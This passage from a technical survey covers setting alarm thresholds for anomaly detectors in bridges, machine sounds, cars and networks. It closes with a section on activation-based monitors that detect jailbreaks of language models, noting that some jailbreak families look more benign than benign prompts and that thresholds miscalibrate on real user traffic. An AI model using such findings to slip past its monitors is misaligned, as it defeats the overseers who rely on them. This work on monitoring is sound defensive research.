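f = √(K/M) / 2π,

so losing 2% of the stiffness lowers the frequency by about 1%. Temperature also changes stiffness, and its effect can hide that of damage.

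KW51 is a 115-metre steel railway bridge near Leuven, Belgium, with 14 natural frequencies tracked hourly. *Covariate-Dependent Functional Principal Component Analysis for SHM* (2026) reports that temperature significantly affected most of these frequencies, particularly during frost, in four years of data starting in October 2018. One frequency tends to rise as the daily temperature falls, and *Structural Health Monitoring with Functional Data* (2024) reports outlying values for it between 18 January and 2 February 2019.

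The training data in *Covariate-Adjusted Functional Data Analysis for Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) cover 200 days, from 2 October 2018 to 19 April 2019. The researchers stopped there to exclude later strengthening work on the bridge. Those 4,800 hours include only one winter and no summer, and only 129 of the daily records are complete. *Higher-Order Multivariate Environmental Influences in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026), which uses data from before the strengthening work, reports that readings are sparse and the model is less certain below freezing and in hot, humid weather, which is rare in Belgium.

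The Z24, a bridge that once stood between Bern and Zurich, is a standard benchmark for using vibration to detect damage, according to *A new perspective on Bayesian Operational Modal Analysis* (2024). The bridge was monitored before it was deliberately damaged. Researchers often use the data to study how damage and temperature change the bridge's vibration, according to *A Robust Probabilistic Approach to Stochastic Subspace Identification* (2023).

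An invented example shows how a missing season can affect detection. Suppose a bridge vibrates at 5 Hz at 10 °C and its frequency falls by 0.01 Hz for each degree of warming, with random errors of standard deviation 0.02 Hz. The detector predicts the frequency from the temperature and raises an alarm when the reading is more than 0.052 Hz from the prediction, which gives a nominal false-positive rate of 1%. Damage that lowers the frequency by 0.08 Hz triggers the alarm 92% of the time.

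Suppose that each degree of cooling raises the frequency twice as much below freezing as above it, but the ambient data include no measurements from below freezing. At −10 °C the healthy bridge vibrates 0.1 Hz above the prediction, and the detector flags it 99% of the time. The same damage brings the frequency back to within 0.02 Hz of the prediction, so the detector flags the damaged bridge only 6% of the time. As in the car experiment, the harmful change makes the system look more normal.

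### Machine sounds with ten clips from the changed condition

Task 2 of the yearly DCASE Challenge (Detection and Classification of Acoustic Scenes and Events) tests how well systems detect faulty machines by sound when the training data contain only normal recordings and very few from a changed condition. In the 2025 task, the training set for each machine has 990 clips from the usual condition and ten from a changed one (Nishida, Harada and colleagues, 2025, *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2025 Challenge Task 2*). The clips last 6 to 10 seconds. For the seven machines used to develop the systems, the test set contains 100 normal and 100 faulty clips drawn from both conditions. The system is not given the condition each test clip comes from.

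In *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2*, Nishida, Harada and colleagues (2026) kept the 990 and ten clips but recorded each with one microphone near the machine and one further away. According to DCASE's *Noise-aware Unsupervised Anomalous Sound Detection for Machine Condition Monitoring* (2026), the wind speed changes for the fan, the product model for the gearbox, and the car model, speed and microphone for the toy car.

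The organisers provide a simple autoencoder as a baseline. The table shows its average AUROC over five training runs on the six machines that appear in both years.

| Machine | 2025, usual condition | 2025, changed condition | 2026, usual condition | 2026, changed condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy car | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Bearing | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Fan | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
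| Gearbox | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Slide rail | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Valve | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

For most machines, the baseline performs at or below chance in the changed condition. The valve is an exception in both years, so a changed condition does not always worsen detection.

The autoencoder may still be able to detect faults in the changed condition despite the low figures, because the organisers compare the normal clips from one condition with the faulty clips from both. Suppose half of the faulty clips come from each condition, and every normal clip from the changed condition scores higher than every faulty clip from the usual one. An AUROC of 0.76 within the changed condition would then appear as 0.38, the toy car's result in 2026. The AUROC for the usual condition would look too good, because faulty clips from the changed condition would easily score above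 the usual condition's normal clips. The figures measure how well one threshold could work for both conditions, which is what a factory needs if it does not know the condition.

Better methods help, but the problem remains hard. In 2026, a team from Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories placed first of 51 (MERL, 2026). Its official score was 70.2 out of 100, against 59.8 for the baseline (DCASE, 2026). The score combines the AUROC for each condition with a version restricted to low false-positive rates, and it covers five machines that the teams had not seen while developing their systems.

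### Choosing what to record

A list of everything that might change the readings is a better starting point than a target number of hours. For machines, the list includes speed, load, temperature, background noise and the position of the microphone. For devices in a home, Meidan and colleagues mention the people who use them, the network and rare operations such as restarting a webcam. A list drawn up from the outside can miss something important, such as how the operating system shares out work in the self-driving software.

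There are soon too many combinations to record. Four factors with three levels each, such as low, medium and high speed, have 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen captures can include every pair of levels of any two factors. These captures cover any effect that depends on two factors at a time, but can miss one that requires three particular levels together.

Operators can also provoke conditions that ordinary use rarely produces. Alsharnouby and Somayaji stress-tested the USB disk driver during training so that all its threads had work to do. The driver then triggered no false alarms in their one-hour preliminary runs, but it did in three of the six longer tests, so provoking the known causes of variation had not covered all normal behavior.

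An operator could build most of the reference data from planned captures, which cover known conditions well, and then add randomly timed captures, spread over as much of the year as possible, which can reveal unknown ones. The two kinds should be analysed separately, because the Good–Turing estimate and the 22% bound are valid only for captures drawn from the same distribution as future use. A plan that gives every condition equal time also distorts the proportions of normal behaviour in the data.

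Recording several systems at once can shorten the recording period. A device in one home may restart only once a month, but among 100 identical devices a restart occurs several times a day. Meidan and colleagues argue for sharing traffic data between homes for this reason. Recording more devices does not help with conditions that affect them all together, such as a season or a software update.

### The cost of a broader model of normal

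Every condition added to the ambient data gives an attacker more behaviour to imitate. Suppose a sensor's readings range from 0 to 100, and in any one operating state 99% of normal readings fall within a band about five units wide. A detector that accepts only this band misses about 5% of attacks that produce a random value in the range. If the ambient data cover ten states with separate bands, and the detector accepts readings in any of them regardless of the current state, it misses about half.

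Leaving conditions out does not avoid this problem. Bolzoni and Etalle explain in *APHRODITE* that a detector for computer networks flags too much legitimate traffic if its training period is too short. The operator can compensate by raising the threshold, but then the detector also accepts more attacks. Recording the missing conditions is more precise, because it widens what the detector accepts only where normal behaviour has been found, whereas a higher threshold widens it in every direction.

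A broad model is most likely to miss subtle faults. Moving a microphone or changing its type can alter the recorded sound of a machine much more than a subtle fault does, according to *Handling Domain Shifts for Anomalous Sound Detection* (2025). A detector that learns to ignore such changes may also ignore the fault.

The 2025 sound competition offers some evidence of this trade-off. Among the top 20 teams, those with a higher AUROC in the changed condition tended to have a lower one in the usual condition. This could partly be a selection effect, because a team that was weak in one condition had to be strong in the other to reach the top 20. Across all 35 teams, 25 beat the baseline in the changed condition, six in the usual condition and four in both. Four is about the number we would expect if success in the two conditions were unrelated. Most teams therefore beat the baseline only in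 the changed condition, but the results don't show that improving there caused them to fall short in the usual condition.

The main alternative is to build one model per operating state. In the example with ten states, a detector that is given the current state accepts only that state's band and again misses about 5% of the random attacks. The same idea works for a condition that varies continuously. The bridge detector that predicts the frequency from the temperature catches the damage 92% of the time. Without the temperature, it would have to accept the whole yearly range of frequencies and would catch the damage only 5% of the time, assuming temperatures over the year have a standard deviation of 8 °C.

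This is common practice in machine monitoring. *How Much Does Machine Identity Matter in Anomalous Sound Detection* (2026) explains that teams either train a separate model for each machine or give a shared model the machine's identity during the test. The distant microphone in the 2026 competition has a related purpose. It records more of the background noise and less of the machine, which helps to separate the machine's sound from the noise.

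Training a separate model for each state requires more data. If an operator divides 12 captures evenly among six states, each model is trained on only two, and the sampling errors described in the previous section grow. Someone also has to define the states and decide how to handle transitions, such as a car slowing down before it reverses.

A detector that uses separate models for different operating states must get the state from a source that an attacker cannot change. If a car's detector chooses its model by the reported speed, an attacker who falsifies the speed can also choose the model. Without a trustworthy source, the detector can score each reading under every model and keep the lowest anomaly score. But it then accepts any reading that would be normal in some state, and so loses most of its advantage over a single broad model.

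The organisers of the sound competition tested such a rule in a second version of their baseline. This version calculates two Mahalanobis distances from the autoencoder's errors, one with the covariance matrix for the usual condition and one with the matrix for the changed condition, and keeps the smaller. Compared with the plain autoencoder, it raised the toy car's AUROC in the changed condition from 0.38 to 0.53 in 2026. But the valve's AUROC fell from about 0.68 to 0.57 in both conditions, and the fan's in 2025 stayed at 0.39 in the changed condition. The rule may not have helped more because the matrix for the changed condition describes errors in 640 features but comes from only ten clips.

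## How the alarm threshold depends on the calibration data

Even a well-fitted score needs a threshold, which operators usually set at a high quantile of the calibration scores.

### From a quantile to a p-value

With 1,000 calibration scores and a target false alarm rate of 1%, the operator sets the threshold at the tenth highest score. Some detectors instead take the quantile from their training scores, which is how *FourStat* (2026) defines quantile thresholding. This can set the threshold far too low, as in the Mahalanobis example with 50 features.

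A conformal p-value expresses the quantile rule as a number for each observation. If S₁, …, Sₙ are the calibration scores, the p-value of a new observation x is

p(x) = (1 + number of Sᵢ ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1).

If three of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new score, the p-value p(x) is 4/1,000, or 0.4%. The detector raises an alarm when p(x) is at most α, the nominal false-positive rate.

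If a new normal observation is exchangeable with the calibration observations, the probability of a false alarm is at most α. This is because the new score is equally likely to take any position when ranked with the n calibration scores, so it is among the k highest with probability k/(n + 1). With 200 calibration scores and a 5% target, the detector flags a score that is among the ten highest of the 201, which happens 4.98% of the time for normal observations. The 1 in the numerator of the p-value counts the new observation itself. Without it, a score above all the calibration scores would have a p-value of zero, even though a normal observation has a 1 in 201 chance of scoring that high.

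Exchangeability is a strong assumption for recordings made over time. Hennhöfer and colleagues point out that serial dependence violates it, because the order of the observations then carries information. One remedy is to treat each capture as a single observation and use its highest score. If 12 calibration captures and a new normal capture are exchangeable, the new one has the highest score of all 13 with probability 1/13, or 7.7%. A threshold chosen from the 12 calibration scores therefore cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below 7.7% per capture, however many messages the captures contain.

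The calibration data must also be free of attacks. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains why hidden anomalies make conformal p-values conservative, so that the detector raises fewer alarms than intended. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 calibration observations are attacks and that every attack scores higher than every normal observation. With a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score, which belongs to an attack. The detector raises no false alarms, but it catches a new attack of the same kind only if it scores among the ten highest of the 21 attacks, which has a probability of 48%. With clean calibration data, the detector would catch every attack.

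### How many calibration scores are enough

The realised false-positive rate varies from one calibration set to another. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* gives its exact distribution for independent scores without ties:

realised rate ~ Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ), where ℓ = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋.

The alarm threshold is the ℓ-th highest of the n calibration scores, and the realised false-alarm rate is the share of all normal scores above it. Replacing each calibration score with the share of normal scores above it gives n independent numbers, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The realised rate is the ℓ-th smallest of these numbers, so it follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution.

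With 200 calibration scores and a 5% target, the realised false-alarm rate follows a Beta(10, 191) distribution. Its average is 4.98%, and nine calibration sets in ten give a rate between 2.7% and 7.7%. With 1,000 scores and a 1% target, the range is about 0.5% to 1.6%. The relative spread is similar because it depends mainly on nα, the expected number of calibration scores above the threshold, which is 10 in both cases. The standard deviation of the realised rate is roughly 1/√(nα) of the target. Reducing it to a tenth of the target requires 10,000 independent scores for a 1% target and a million for a 0.01% target.

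An operator who needs an upper limit on the false-alarm rate can set the threshold at the highest calibration score. With n independent calibration scores, the probability that the actual rate exceeds r is then (1 − r)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 1%, the operator needs 299 scores. For a limit of 0.1%, the operator needs 2,995.

This limit lowers the detection rate. With 299 scores, the false-alarm rate averages only 0.33%, so the threshold is usually higher than a 1% rate requires. With 473 scores, the operator can use the second-highest score as the threshold and still have 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 1%.

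### A guarantee on average and a guarantee for one calibration set

The conformal guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets an operator might have collected. An operator has only one such set, and its errors persist until the threshold is changed. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, notes that the error rate exceeds its target for about half of all large calibration sets. With 200 calibration scores and a 5% target, the share is 45%, calculated from the Beta distribution.

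To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, the operator with 200 scores must move the threshold from the tenth-highest score to the fifth-highest, which lowers the average rate to 2.5%. Pournaderi also quotes a simpler bound, under which the rate exceeds the target by γ or more with probability at most exp(−2nγ²). For 200 scores and 95% confidence, γ is 8.7 percentage points. The bound is no help here because γ is larger than the 5% target. The exact distribution is much more useful for small calibration sets.

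*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* provides a stricter correction that holds for every threshold at once, so the operator can choose the false-positive target α after seeing the scores. With 1,000 calibration scores and 90% confidence, the correction raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. It also raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046, so the operator can't use a target below that.

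P-values computed from the same calibration set also depend on one another. This is a problem if an operator combines all the p-values from a recording to test whether it contains any attack, because Fisher's method, a standard way to combine them, assumes they are independent. The same work shows that, for large samples, a test meant to reject 5% of attack-free recordings rejects 20.5% of them when each recording has three times as many observations as the calibration set. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, it rejects about 72% or more.

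### Limiting the share of alarms that are false

An operator can limit the expected share of alarms that are false, called the false discovery rate, instead of the share of normal observations flagged. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this for a batch of m observations. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m, where α is now the target false discovery rate, and flags the k observations with the smallest p-values.

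The procedure can work well when the calibration data match the test data and there are enough anomalies. Hennhöfer and colleagues demonstrated it on the public Shuttle dataset with 1,000 calibration observations and a 20% target. In their run, 18% of the flagged observations were normal, and the detector found 99% of the anomalies.

A small calibration set can prevent detection even when the score is perfect. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, consider 1,000 calibration observations, a batch of 1,000 test observations and a 10% target. Five of the test observations are anomalies, and all five score above every normal observation. Their p-values are 1/1,001, the lowest possible. To flag only these five, the procedure would need p-values of at most 0.1 × 5/1,000, or 0.0005, which is about half that. It can therefore flag them only if enough normal observations also get very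 low p-values. The power, or average share of anomalies found, is only 0.031.

With ten anomalies in the batch, the power is 1 because the tenth-smallest p-value only has to be 0.001 or less. More calibration data can also increase the power, but the increase is abrupt. With five anomalies, going from 1,998 to 1,999 calibration scores raises the power from 0.333 to 1, because the smallest possible p-value falls to exactly 0.0005.

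Imperfect scores add a second difficulty, because only anomalies with extremely low p-values are flagged. Hennhöfer and Preisach compared two simulated scores with the same AUROC of 0.9, using 1,000 calibration scores and batches with 5% anomalies. The first had a power of 0.0002 and the second 0.495. The second score gave more of the anomalies extreme values, which greatly affects how many pass the threshold but barely changes the AUROC.

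The same study also measured how much power is lost by protecting against an unlucky calibration set. In a simulation with a good score and 1,000 calibration observations, the false discovery rate exceeded its 10% target for 31% of calibration sets. The stricter correction cut this to at most 2%, but power fell from 0.557 to 0.050 or less. With 5,000 calibration observations, power fell much less, from 0.608 to between 0.424 and 0.515, depending on the confidence required.

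### False alarms per hour

Even a low false-positive rate can produce many false alarms. The ROAD test logs that Blevins and colleagues used contain 1,588,263 messages, at about 2,300 a second. If a detector scores every message and has a false-positive rate of 0.01%, it raises about 800 false alarms an hour, or one every four to five seconds. Blevins and colleagues do not resolve how to set a threshold without attack data.

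False alarms often come in clusters, because one unusual moment can produce many high scores in a row. *Sequential Score Adaptation with Extreme Value Theory for Robust Railway Track Inspection* (2015) mentions a standard measure of this clustering, the extremal index, which is one divided by the average number of exceedances in a cluster. With an index of 0.01, the 800 alarms would form about eight episodes an hour, which a driver would find less annoying but still far too frequent.

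The number of alarms also depends on what the detector counts as an observation. *Incorporating Gradients to Rules* (2024) compares CAPTAIN, a detector that adapts its rules for monitoring events on computers, with two earlier systems on one public dataset. CAPTAIN raised 1,099 false alarms, a rate of 0.0212%, while ShadeWatcher, one of the earlier systems, raised 2,405, a rate of 0.332%. The rates differ by a factor of almost 16 but the counts by a factor of only 2.2, so the rates must have different denominators. The count, or the count per hour, is a better guide to an operator's workload.

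Counting false alarms per hour also lets an operator work out how much attack-free data is needed to support a claim about their rate. If false alarms occur independently at an average rate of one an hour, the probability of seeing none in three hours is e⁻³, or 5%. An operator therefore needs about three hours without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is at most one an hour. Even using all three hours of ROAD's ambient data for this test could not support a stronger claim. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is at most one a month would take about three months without a false alarm.

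### When most alarms are false

How many false alarms are tolerable depends on how common attacks are. Let π be the share of observations that belong to attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alarm is real is

P(attack | alarm) = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f].

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied this to a small computer network that produces a million log records a day. He assumed two attacks a day, each affecting ten records, so π is 0.00002. Even if the detector catches every attack, f has to be 0.001% or lower for about two thirds of the alarms to be real. With the same f and a more realistic detection rate of 70%, the share is 58%.

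Writing the rule as odds makes it easier to see which quantity matters most. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) uses the form

odds that an alarm is real = (d/f) × π/(1 − π).

Improving the detection rate from 70% to 100% multiplies the odds that an alarm is real by only 1.4, while reducing the false-positive rate tenfold multiplies them by ten. If a normality shift raises the false-positive rate in Axelsson's example from 0.001% to 0.01%, the odds fall from two to one in favour to five to one against, and only 17% of alarms are real.

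Axelsson believed that security staff would learn to ignore all alarms if a high share of them were false. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, cites research in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggesting that most operators would lose faith in a device well before half of its alarms were false. Axelsson knew of no such experiments in computer security, and the figure of two attacks a day was also an assumption.

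Attacks on any one car are presumably much rarer. If a car is attacked once in 10,000 hours of driving and the detector always catches the attack, at least half of the alarms will be real only if the detector raises at most one false alarm in those 10,000 hours. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 hours of driving without a false alarm. A manufacturer could collect that much data by driving 1,000 cars for 30 hours each, but the data may not include winter driving.

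### Many signals and many detectors

Each additional threshold adds another chance of a false alarm. CANet's 20 thresholds have a combined nominal rate of at most about 0.2%, but Hanselmann and colleagues found that it flagged between 0.4% and 1.0% of attack-free test data, depending on the network's size and on whether the data were real or synthetic. The number of thresholds therefore does not explain all of the false alarms. Some thresholds may have been too low because the calibration data contained few independent extremes, or the test data may have differed from the calibration data. Hanselmann and colleagues consider even these rates too high for a car, where an alarm might signal the driver to stop, and say that this use requires no false alarms.

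The simplest correction divides the target false-alarm rate by the number of signals. For a combined rate of 0.01%, each of 20 signals gets 0.0005%, or one score in 200,000. Estimating such extreme quantiles takes far more calibration data. Alternatively, the operator can scale the signals' scores to make them comparable, keep only the highest at each moment, and set one threshold from those maxima. This method requires only one quantile and no assumption about how the signals depend on one another. However, a signal with occasional extreme scores can raise the threshold for all the others.

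Large computer networks have the same problem on a greater scale. Bridges, Jamieson and Reed (2017), in *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors*, worked with about 2,500 detectors that produced about two million scores in five hours. Each detector has a probability model of normal traffic. For each observation, it computes a p-value, which is the probability under the model of an observation at least as unlikely. If the models are correct, the expected number of alarms is at most the p-value threshold times the number of scores. An operator who can investigate ten alarms an hour would therefore divide ten by the 400,000 scores produced each hour and set the threshold at 0.000025, without tuning each detector separately.

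The operator cannot always use the full alarm budget, because when many observations are equally likely, the detector has to flag all of them or none. Bridges and colleagues give an example with three possible outcomes in which a small change to the threshold raises the share of observations flagged from zero to one sixth.

The limit on alarms holds only if the data follow the models. In a second experiment, on a detector that fits a Gaussian to network traffic every 30 seconds, Bridges and colleagues could not keep the number of alarms within the limit and concluded that the Gaussian was a poor fit. A wave of attacks could also push the count over the limit, so an excess of alarms does not alone prove the model wrong.

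### The price of a higher threshold

The table shows how many attacks a higher threshold misses in the earlier sensor example (mean 0, standard deviation 1, score |x|), with no shift. The hourly figures assume 2,300 readings a second, as on the ROAD car's network.

| Nominal rate | Threshold | False alarms per hour | Detection, attack adds 3 | Detection, attack adds 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.58 | 82,800 | 66% | 99% |
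| 0.1% | 3.29 | 8,280 | 39% | 96% |
| 0.01% | 3.89 | 828 | 19% | 87% |
| 0.001% | 4.42 | 83 | 8% | 72% |

A stricter threshold lowers the detection rate sharply for subtle attacks and moderately for large ones. If an attack lasts for several readings, the detector can reduce this loss by averaging them. When each reading has a standard deviation of 1, the mean of four independent readings has a standard deviation of 0.5, so an attack that adds 3 to each reading shifts the mean by six standard deviations. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 0.001%, averaging raises the detection rate from 8% to 94%. Consecutive messages from a car are not independent, so averaging them would raise the detection rate less.

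A normality shift also changes the false-alarm rate by a larger factor when the threshold is stricter. The next table gives the actual rates if the operator keeps the old threshold after the mean moves to 1 or the standard deviation grows to 1.5.

| Nominal rate | Realised rate, mean moves to 1 | Realised rate, spread grows to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| 0.01% | 0.19% | 0.95% |
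| 0.001% | 0.032% | 0.32% |

The shifted mean multiplies the 1% rate by about six and the 0.001% rate by 32. The wider spread multiplies the 0.001% rate by more than 300. Very small rates change the most because the density of a Gaussian falls by a growing factor with each step into the tail. Averaging four readings makes the problem worse, because it magnifies a harmless shift as much as an attack. With this averaging, a nominal rate of 0.001% becomes 0.78% if the mean moves to 1.

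An operator who notices the extra false alarms can collect new normal readings and raise the threshold until the false alarm rate is back to 1%. With the mean at 1, this raises the threshold from 2.58 to about 3.33. The table shows the results for an attack that adds 3 to the reading and for one that subtracts 3. The last row uses |x − 1|, the distance from the new mean, as the score instead of |x|.

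| Response to the shift | False-positive rate | Detection, attack adds 3 | Detection, attack subtracts 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the threshold at 2.58 | 5.8% | 92% | 28% |
| Raise the threshold to 3.33 | 1% | 75% | 9% |
| Correct the score, threshold 2.58 | 1% | 66% | 66% |

Raising the threshold cuts detection of an attack centred at 4 from 92% to 75%. This is still higher than the 66% detected before the shift, because the shift and the attack push the reading in the same direction. An attack in the other direction brings the reading back towards the old mean, and the raised threshold catches only 9% of such attacks. An operator who tested the new threshold only on attacks that increase the reading would miss this weakness.

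### Why fitting the tail does not solve the problem

A quantile of the calibration scores cannot describe events rarer than one in n, where n is the number of scores. Extreme value theory offers a way to extrapolate. Its most common form, peaks over threshold, first picks a preliminary level u that a small share p_u of the calibration scores exceed. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which scores exceed a high enough u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. This distribution has a scale σ and a shape ξ, which determines how heavy the tail is. After estimating both, the operator sets the alarm threshold for a target rate α at

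t = u + (σ/ξ)[(p_u/α)^ξ − 1],

or at u + σ ln(p_u/α) if ξ is zero. A related method described in *FourStat* divides the scores into blocks and fits a distribution to the highest score in each.

The extrapolation can be very uncertain. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 independent calibration scores exceed u, the true shape is 0 and the true scale is 1. For a target of 0.001%, the correct threshold is u + ln(2,000), or about u + 7.6. Estimating the shape and scale from the 200 exceedances gives a threshold with a standard error of about 1.6. If the estimated threshold is 1.6 too low, the actual rate is about five times the target.

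Researchers do not always test such extreme targets. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) notes that the method can in principle go below one in n, but evaluates it only at 1% and 0.1%. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) fits the highest 2% of scores, requires at least 30 exceedances and targets a rate of 1%. If 30 exceedances make up 2% of the scores, there are about 1,500 scores, and 15 of them are in the highest 1%, so the method hardly needs to extrapolate.

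Even a perfect fit describes only the tail of the calibration scores. The Gaussian thresholds in the tables above are exact, but a shift still multiplied the false-positive rate by 32 or by more than 300. *Online Electric Vehicle Charging Detection Based on Memory-based Transformer* (2024) states that its method assumes the observations are independent draws from the same distribution.

Extreme events have the same type of distribution whatever the normal events look like, but u, σ and ξ still depend on the data. In the sensor example, the tail is approximately generalised Pareto both before and after the mean moves, but the threshold for a 1% rate differs. *Beyond Static Thresholds* (2025), which concerns floods of signalling messages in mobile networks, nevertheless presents extreme value theory as a remedy for drift, on the grounds that the type of distribution stays the same.

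Some versions therefore keep updating the fit. In the streaming version used to detect vehicle charging, a score below u changes nothing, and a score between u and the alarm threshold updates the threshold. A score above the alarm threshold raises an alarm but doesn't update the threshold, so an obvious attack can't raise it. But if a harmless change pushes all normal scores above the threshold, the detector flags every one of them and never adapts. If scores rise slowly instead, the threshold can rise with them, whether the cause is the weather or an attacker who raises them gradually.

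*Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for Robust Modeling of Heavy-tailed Time Series* (2021) describes a variant that subtracts a moving average of recent normal points before fitting the tail. According to the paper, this relaxes the assumption of a stable distribution only slightly. Subtracting an average can correct for a slow change in level, but not for a change in spread.

The spacecraft method adapts its threshold by refitting the tail to new calibration scores in each time window. To prevent abrupt changes, it moves the threshold only 5% of the way towards the newly fitted value, and never by more than 5% of its current value. If the fitted value tripled and stayed there, the threshold in use would take 40 windows to come within 10% of it. Faster updates would shorten the period of false alarms, but any attack included in the calibration scores could also raise the threshold sooner.

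If the calibration data omit a harmless condition, the false-positive rate can have a minimum that fitting a tail to the calibration scores cannot reveal. Suppose a car spends 5% of its time in a harmless condition that the operator never recorded and that always scores above the alarm threshold. The actual false-positive rate is then at least 5%, whether the nominal rate is 1% or 0.001%. Reweighting the calibration scores cannot help, because none of them comes from that condition. The operator could raise the threshold above the new scores after observing them, but the detector would then miss every attack that scores no higher than those scores.

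## Monitors that read the internal activity of language models

Users can type anything into a chatbot, so recording the full range of its normal use is even harder than it is for a car. The large language model behind a chatbot splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt meant to defeat that training. Some monitors look for jailbreaks in the activations instead of the text, because the activations may reflect harmful intent even when the wording does not.

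Reading a model's activations takes little extra computation because the model has already produced them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Anthropic, considers a simple classifier that reads every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters. The classifier needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters reading the text.

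### What the detectors compare

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that read a model's internal activity and one that reads only the text. All five set their threshold at a quantile of the scores for benign calibration prompts, but they compute those scores differently.

The linear probe is a supervised classifier that learns one weight per activation from 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts, then scores a new prompt by adding up its weighted activations. GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients, which record how training on that prompt would adjust the model's parameters, with the gradients of known safe and unsafe prompts. HiddenDetect checks the middle and later layers for activity related to refusing a request. None of the three is a distance-from-normal detector, because each score depends on what harmful prompts or refusals look like.

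MTK is a hybrid. It uses the same 1,600 prompts as the linear probe, but as reference points. At each layer, it sorts them by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt and computes

r = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) Σ mⱼ,

where mⱼ is the number of malicious reference prompts that are closer than the j-th closest benign one, and the sum runs over the k closest benign prompts. The result is the average position of those k prompts in the combined list. If k is 3 and the list begins benign, malicious, benign, benign, the benign prompts hold positions 1, 3 and 4, so r is 2.67.

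An isolation forest, the random-splitting method also used on the Kyoto traffic, then scores the values of r across the layers. The score measures how far a prompt departs from the pattern of benign prompts, whether r is unusually high or low. Detecting low values matters for a family of attacks called SAA, because on three of the four models tested, SAA prompts had fewer malicious neighbours ahead of the benign ones than benign prompts did. Judged by r alone, these attacks looked more benign than benign prompts, much as the injected messages in the 2018 car experiment looked more normal than ordinary driving.

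The text-only baseline, windowed perplexity, measures how poorly a language model predicts each stretch of the prompt. It uses no examples of attacks, but its standard for normal text comes from the language model's training data rather than from recordings of the chatbot in use.

### Thresholds set on curated prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues ran the five detectors on four open models with seven or eight billion parameters (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna), using attacks from 12 published families of jailbreaks. They first calibrated the detectors on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, setting each threshold to flag 5% of benign prompts. On other Dolly prompts, MTK's false-positive rate stayed close to 5%.

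They then applied the same thresholds to benign prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of prompts from real chatbot users. MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the ToxicChat prompts, depending on the model. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model flagged more than 5% of prompts. The exception was HiddenDetect on Mistral, at 1.6%. Among the other 19, GradSafe flagged 28.6% on Mistral, while HiddenDetect flagged 5.2% on Llama-3, which is one prompt more than 5% of the 500 tested.

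A threshold based on only 200 scores is imprecise, so some of these rates would have differed from 5% by chance. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that chance alone would rarely produce a rate above about 9%. On ToxicChat, 16 of the 20 combinations had rates above that.

To test whether the Dolly threshold failed because of the kind of prompts or their small number, the researchers also calibrated MTK on subsets of ToxicChat the same size as the Dolly set. These thresholds produced fewer false alarms than the Dolly threshold, which suggests that the kind of prompt was the problem. Thresholds also transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though not perfectly. The size-matched comparison covers only MTK, but the other detectors used the same 200 Dolly prompts and mostly erred in the same direction.

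Part of the explanation for MTK and the linear probe is that 300 of their 800 benign reference prompts also come from Dolly. Tehabsim and colleagues removed exact duplicates from the calibration set, but the remaining Dolly prompts still resemble the reference prompts and get low scores, so the threshold is too low for prompts from other sources. This overlap cannot be the whole explanation, because the perplexity baseline has no Dolly prompts in its reference data and still flagged 12% to 17% of ToxicChat prompts.

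Attacks mislabeled as benign could also inflate the false-positive rate. Software assigned the labels in WildChat and may have missed some attacks. Removing the prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak hardly changed the results, so obvious attacks were not responsible, though subtler ones may have contributed.

### The cost of a corrected threshold

Recalibrating on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts brought the false-positive rates back near 5%. MTK, for example, then flagged 3.2% to 5.4% of other ToxicChat prompts. The table shows the effect on the linear probe and GradSafe. The "Flagged" column shows the share of benign ToxicChat prompts flagged at the Dolly threshold, and the other columns show the average detection rate over the 12 families.

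| Model | Probe: flagged | Probe: detection, Dolly threshold | Probe: detection, ToxicChat threshold | GradSafe: flagged | GradSafe: detection, Dolly threshold | GradSafe: detection, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 7.8% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% | 11.0% | 85.6% | 64.6% |
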